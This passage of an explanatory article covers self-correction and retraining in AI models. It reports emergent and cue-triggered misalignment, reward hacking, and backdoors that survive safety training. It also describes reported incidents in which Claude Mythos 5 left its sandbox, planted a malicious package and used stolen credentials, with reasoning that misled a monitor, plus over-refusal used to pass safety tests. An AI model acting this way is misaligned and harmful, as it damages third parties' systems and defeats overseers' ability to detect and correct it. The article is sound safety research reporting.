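- They took the majority votes once from the original model and kept them fixed, which made training more stable without lowering its performance much.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the questions, chosen by how strongly the model's answers agreed, and saw continued improvement over three passes through the data.

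Early stopping uses known answers, which provide outside information. Fixed votes add none, but they prevent the model from increasing its reward by changing the target. Any question the original majority got wrong keeps its wrong label.

Training on very small sets also avoided a drop in accuracy. With the 30 AIME questions, the model soon settled on one answer to each. All its samples then agreed, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Larger sets keep supplying questions on which the model's samples differ, so it can always gain more reward by making them agree.

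### Follow-ups from 2026

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence, and all five methods improved the model at first and later made it worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy per token made them repetitive, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Even the most stable settings for majority voting failed after about 1,000 updates.

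They also trained a model on 25 questions, one at a time, with a confidence reward. For 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Two other answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. Yet training on any one of six questions that the model kept getting wrong led it to start answering two unseen questions correctly. This is a favourable case, because the model had also learned to answer those two when it trained on them directly, but it shows how shared weights could produce gains even when many votes are wrong.

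Shared weights may also explain why collapse spreads. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces it to updates for many questions pushing the network in a common direction. In its experiments, removing this direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was also worse with more training questions and with a higher-entropy starting model. The theory explains collapse better than it predicts it, since its predictions were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

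Other researchers monitor the votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share and how often the leader changes, and intervenes when a question seems at risk. But these measurements can't distinguish a stable correct majority from a stable wrong one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a majority may reflect a systematic error, in which case more samples make the wrong answer look more certain.

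*Co-rewarding* (2025) separates the reward from the current policy and compares answers across different views of the data. This makes trivial agreement harder, but an error that appears in every view can still be rewarded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before the vote. A tool can overturn a popular wrong answer because its result doesn't depend on how many samples agree.

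### Models that grade their own answers

A model can also grade its own answers instead of counting votes. Training on these grades helps if the model approves correct answers more often than wrong ones to the same question. If it approves 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, correct answers earn more reward on average, so training makes them more likely even though the grades are often mistaken. But if it misinterprets the question and approves 60% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, training reinforces the misinterpretation.

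Self-grading is most promising when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the puzzle Countdown, for example, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination may take many attempts, but checking it takes only simple arithmetic. Preliminary evidence from He and colleagues suggests that rewards from this kind of self-verification can keep improving a model without the collapse they saw when rewards were based on votes or confidence.

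They expect more from compilers and proof checkers, which don't become less reliable as the model changes. These tools supply information from outside the model, as the rules do in Go, but models can still exploit gaps in their checks.

### Learning to adapt without new weights

All the methods so far change the weights, but an agent with memory can also correct itself during an attempt. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained agents to do this with a *recurrent* network, which passes a set of internal numbers from each step to the next. The network receives the agent's observations, actions and rewards, along with a signal when an episode ends. It keeps these numbers across several episodes in the same environment, so the agent can use what happened in one episode to do better in the next.

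According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the weights only once every K episodes, while the internal numbers adapt throughout. The algorithm maximizes the total reward over all K episodes, so exploring early is worthwhile.

Suppose every building a robot enters has a weak charger worth 0.6 and a door. The door leads to a dock worth 1 in half the buildings and to nothing in the rest. If the robot has only one episode per building, the door is worth 0.5 on average, so it should take the weak charger. With five episodes, always using the weak charger earns 3. Trying the door first earns 5 in half the buildings and 0 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 in the others, for an average of 3.7. Training over five episodes can therefore teach the robot to try the door first and return to the weak charger if there is no dock. It then makes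 this correction in a new building without updating its weights.

After training, Duan and colleagues' agents performed nearly as well on new small problems as human-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees. The method also worked on a navigation task with camera images. The agent corrects itself using the rewards it observes, and it learns to do this through varied training. If the door had led to a dock in every training building, the robot would have had no reason to learn what to do after a failure. The agent that kept following an "anti-expert" despite negative rewards may not have learned to respond to them for a similar reason.

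### Training a model to revise its answers

Language models also have a form of memory, since they can read what they have already written. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that trains a model to answer a question and then improve its answer without outside feedback. Rewarding correct answers is not enough, because the model can earn the reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it.

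SCoRe addresses this in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer while a KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would write, so the model has to improve through revision. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus equal to the second reward minus the first, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 2, the revision earns 3 (1 + 2) for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

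On the MATH benchmark, the model's second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training, and the share of correct answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from spoiling fewer correct answers. Supervised training on pairs of wrong and corrected answers worked nearly as well for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but it made the model worse at revising its own programs, which suggests that practising on its own mistakes mattered.

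Spoiling correct answers is a bigger problem for stronger models because they have more correct answers to spoil. Suppose a model revises its first answers, fixing 10% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones. If 60% of its first answers were right, it gains 4 percentage points and loses 6. If 90% were right, it gains 1 point and loses 9.

SCoRe's model revised its answers without help, but it had learned to do so from rewards based on known answers. Many models that check their work as they reason learned to do this the same way. Zuo and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, which developed its long reasoning through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

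### Can models find their own errors?

Language models have improved greatly in the two years since SCoRe, but recent papers still report that self-correction is limited without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that improvement after a search, a test run or a human comment doesn't show that a model can recognize its own mistakes. A fair test has the same model answer, criticize and revise without any of these.

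According to a review in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li (2026) divides self-correction into detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and fixing it. Li found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. Stronger models have fewer errors to correct, and those errors tend to be deeper, so the weaker models' higher correction rate doesn't mean that their final answers are better. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) similarly concludes that models often struggle with deeper reasoning errors unless they have structured or verified guidance.

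*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models have trouble correcting themselves even with access to an oracle, a source of correct feedback. It argues that a model that fails to improve with an oracle will also fail without one. Success with an oracle, however, wouldn't show that a model can improve without it. The result covers only small models, so it is weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

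A convincing explanation of an error isn't good evidence that an agent has corrected it either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared six leading models' explanations of their mistakes with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanations don't always match the models' behavior.

Outside feedback makes self-correction much easier. A model that runs its program and gets an error message doesn't have to detect the failure itself, although it still has to find the cause. But the correction lasts only as long as the message stays in the model's context or memory. If the next session starts with an empty memory and the same weights, the model may well make the same mistake again.

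## Retraining an agent that has gone off course

A correction that should outlast the session has to change the weights, which takes further training. That training repairs the agent only if four conditions hold:

1. Someone notices the deviation.
2. The new training signal penalizes it or rewards something better.
3. The training situations bring it out.
4. The improvement carries over to other situations.

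The network must also still be plastic enough to learn the new behaviour.

Rare deviations make the first and third conditions hard to meet. Suppose a language model misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000. A test of 800 answers has a 45% chance of containing no misbehaviour. If developers retrain the model with GRPO, most groups of answers will contain no misbehaviour to penalize, just as most groups contain no success on a very hard problem.

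Even a common deviation can disappear in training and continue elsewhere. Suppose the designers of the robot that earns extra reward by backing out of its dock and re-entering add a penalty for leaving the dock, but retrain the robot only in a brightly lit workshop. Suppose also that the network computes its preference for shuttling over parking as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is always 1 and x₂ measures brightness, which is 2 in the workshop and 0 in the dim buildings where the robot works. Each update lowers each weight in proportion to its feature, so w₂ falls twice as fast as w₁ during retraining.

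| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Shuttles in the workshop | Shuttles in dim buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| After retraining | 1.8 | −2.4 | 5% | 86% |
| After far more retraining | 0 | −6 | 0.0006% | 50% |

A test in the workshop would suggest that the repair had worked. More training there would help very slowly, because the robot would almost never shuttle and so would rarely be penalized. Retraining in some dim buildings would fix the problem, much as moving the coin in 2% of levels did in CoinRun.

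### Fast reversals

Some misbehaviour is easy to reverse. A language model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as computer code with security holes, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI produced this effect in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code and then retrained the model on good answers.

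After 35 updates, each on four examples of secure code, the share of malicious answers had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the share to 0.5% in the same number of updates.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the network, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the activity of the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. If the bad training mostly strengthened a feature the model already had, that would explain why so little good training was enough to weaken it again.

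In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in models that had behaved well, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought it back almost to normal. This method, called *steering*, changes the network's activity while it runs but not its weights, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't test retraining.

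The choice of good answers still mattered. The model retrained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the model retrained on health advice. Retraining on health advice had reduced the wider misbehaviour more than it reduced the original fault of writing insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal levels after 180 updates, and Wang and colleagues warn that other misaligned behaviours may not be so easy to fix.

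All of this retraining was supervised. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning by rewarding the model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, but they tested the reversal only on GPT-4o after supervised training.

### Misbehaviour that remains behind a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether such repairs hold when a question resembles the bad training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

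They then combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, either mixed together or one after the other. They tested GPT-4o on eight general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the insecure training examples.

| Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
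|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with conversations | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad training shifts the model's behaviour in general and also teaches it behaviour tied to features of the training examples. Harmless conversations counteract the general shift but contain few of the features that trigger the other behaviour. The same thing happened to the robot in the workshop, except that its trigger was dim buildings rather than the code format.

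The last row of the table is much less alarming than the first two. Each of the three trained models gave 100 answers per question, so 0.41% is about ten answers, and these came mainly from two of the eight questions. Retraining after the bad data apparently removed most of the triggered misbehaviour too, whereas mixing mainly confined it to questions with the trigger. The amounts of data also differed, so the order alone may not explain the difference. But the comparison does show that a model can look clean on plain questions whether it misbehaves in 0.41% or 25% of its answers when the trigger is present.

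These experiments used supervised training, but Dubiński and colleagues also describe a reinforcement learning experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their reward-hacking models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misalignment then fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that some deliberately implanted behaviours survived supervised training, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial examples.

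### An automated search for repairs

Developers can find out which retraining will carry over by trying many methods and testing each one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from a research programme at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do this. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time. They read earlier research, proposed methods and shared their results. Each method involved training a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, for about half an hour.

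A separate program scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored zero. The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The program also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

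The best methods improved the scores for all ten failures, as Chen and colleagues report:

| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Stating something the model knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Letting demographic groups influence content | 60% |
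| Revealing private information | 57% |
| Seeking power through harmful or covert actions | 41% |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat the untrained models in almost all simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure. However, the result did not generalize when agents optimized for only one benchmark, so they needed varied tests from the start to find a repair that worked elsewhere.

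Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% used supervised training and 28% used *preference optimization*, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. One method, meant to stop a model from giving in to users, challenged the model's first answer and then paired a reply that kept that answer with one that abandoned it. Reinforcement learning was rare because half an hour of training left too little time for it, so the study is mainly evidence about other ways of retraining a model.

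About 55% of the methods included pairs of nearly identical examples. The best method for addressing deception put a false statement in one text and a true one in an otherwise identical text, and the model learned to correct the first and accept the second. If it had been trained only on false statements, it could have learned to contradict whatever the user supplied. The pairs served the same purpose as corridors with the dock on different sides.

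### What the comparison with people shows

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents overtook it after 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

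The comparison favoured the agents, which could test a method, see its score and revise it, while the people submitted a single proposal without any results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which tends to make it too high. On deception, the best automated methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, and the human proposals closed 20%. But according to Anthropic's summary, the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues treat the result as support for having agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

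The repairs may also have done harm that the checks missed. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so it let these methods through. In a longer run that addressed ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights, the best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers' rules excluded it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. A model can easily satisfy a safety test by refusing more requests, and only a separate test of harmless requests revealed that this had happened.

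Anthropic also tried the approach on a larger system. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The search had optimized scores on this audit directly, which favours the model trained on Sonnet 5's data. The comparison also covered only ten failures, so a similar score doesn't mean the two models are equally safe in general.

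All of this depends on a test for the failure, and the agents had nothing to optimize without one. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### After the attacks on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its own models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required finding a secret on a target machine. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

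The assessment identified two problems: recklessness and *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on with the task. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real.

The problem was hard to notice. Tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents. When the company later ran an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning that excused those actions also misled the monitor. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

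Anthropic then searched its training for a cause and found no single one. Models did show milder biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, such as deciding that a rule didn't matter because the tests wouldn't check it. For Mythos 5, a classifier found such reasoning in 3.4% of episodes early in training, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. None of the five models examined had a higher rate late in training than early on. Anthropic concludes that its training tasks don't seem to reward the behaviour directly.

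But the rate hardly changed for three of the five models, which suggests that reinforcement learning wasn't removing the behaviour either. Anthropic also says it is unclear how closely these mild cases relate to the incident.

In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks with flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The belief behind the excuse was true in training but false when Mythos 5 used the same excuse on the real internet. An agent trained almost entirely in simulations has few chances to learn to tell them from the real world.

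### Adding tasks that reward stopping

Anthropic has since tested a remedy that does use reinforcement learning. It adds *alignment environments*, such as a task that the designers have made impossible with a legitimate obstacle. The model earns the reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. These tasks meet both the second and third conditions, because they bring out the temptation and reward a better response.

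The company had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and another without them. It released the second, which employees found more usable, and now considers leaving the environments out a mistake. In a later experiment, it returned to a version of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training with a wider set of alignment environments. It then measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better:

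- The saved version had an average score of 5.2.
- The released Mythos 5, trained onward from it, scored 4.1.
- The version with more alignment environments scored 2.8.

This is the best evidence in the assessment that extra training helped, because both later models started from the same weights. About half of the total fall also occurred in the released model, so we shouldn't attribute all of it to the new environments. The experiment compares only two finished models, and the tests were simulations that Anthropic had built to provoke biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other models.

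### Why newer models are not a test of retraining

Anthropic also recreated the incidents in simulation and tested eight models. The first column of figures shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, in a cybersecurity exercise. The second shows how often each model tried to leave its isolated test environment, or *sandbox*, during ordinary software work.

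| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted to leave sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The fall from 82% to 31% and 33% doesn't isolate the effect of corrective training, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ from Mythos 5 in other ways too. Anthropic changed the mix of training tasks between models, removed flawed tasks and expanded its alignment environments, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. Three older models had rates of only 21% to 27% before any of the later improvements, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier on this test, and the newer models look more like a return to the earlier range than steady progress. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement.

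The rates are uncertain because an automated auditor adapted each scenario to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The newer models treated situations as fake less often, and when they did, they acted harmfully less often. Anthropic can't rule out that some of the remaining harmful actions happened because the models recognized a simulation.

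### Repaired or hidden?

One view is that deviations like these are ordinary training errors, which developers can fix once they find them. The evidence for this is fairly strong when the fault is known and easy to provoke. A few dozen updates reversed most of GPT-4o's misalignment, the automated search lessened all ten failures, and the alignment environments reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic expects that current methods can fix the specific faults behind the incidents, but it considers reliable alignment of much more powerful models an unsolved problem.

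The opposing worry is that retraining teaches a model to behave well only where developers look. The experiments with cues show that this can happen without any intention to deceive, since a network can learn different responses to different inputs. The amount of misbehaviour that remains seems to depend heavily on what the retraining covers. Very little remained in response to the code format after retraining on 10,000 conversations, but much more remained in agent tasks after safety training on chats.

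The optimistic view is therefore weakest in assuming that developers will find the faults. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cue to try because they had chosen the bad data themselves. A developer who doesn't know what went wrong in training would have to guess from an enormous number of possible cues. Looking inside the network may narrow the search. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while their behavioural test still found no misalignment. But they already knew which fault to look for, and their model had received only brief further training since the version they compared it with.

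A repair may also fail later if developers resume reinforcement learning on other tasks, because those tasks may reward the old behaviour again, as in the example of the robot that learned to park. Training on the corrective tasks alongside the others, as Anthropic did with its alignment environments, reduces this risk because the model keeps earning reward for stopping while it learns the rest.
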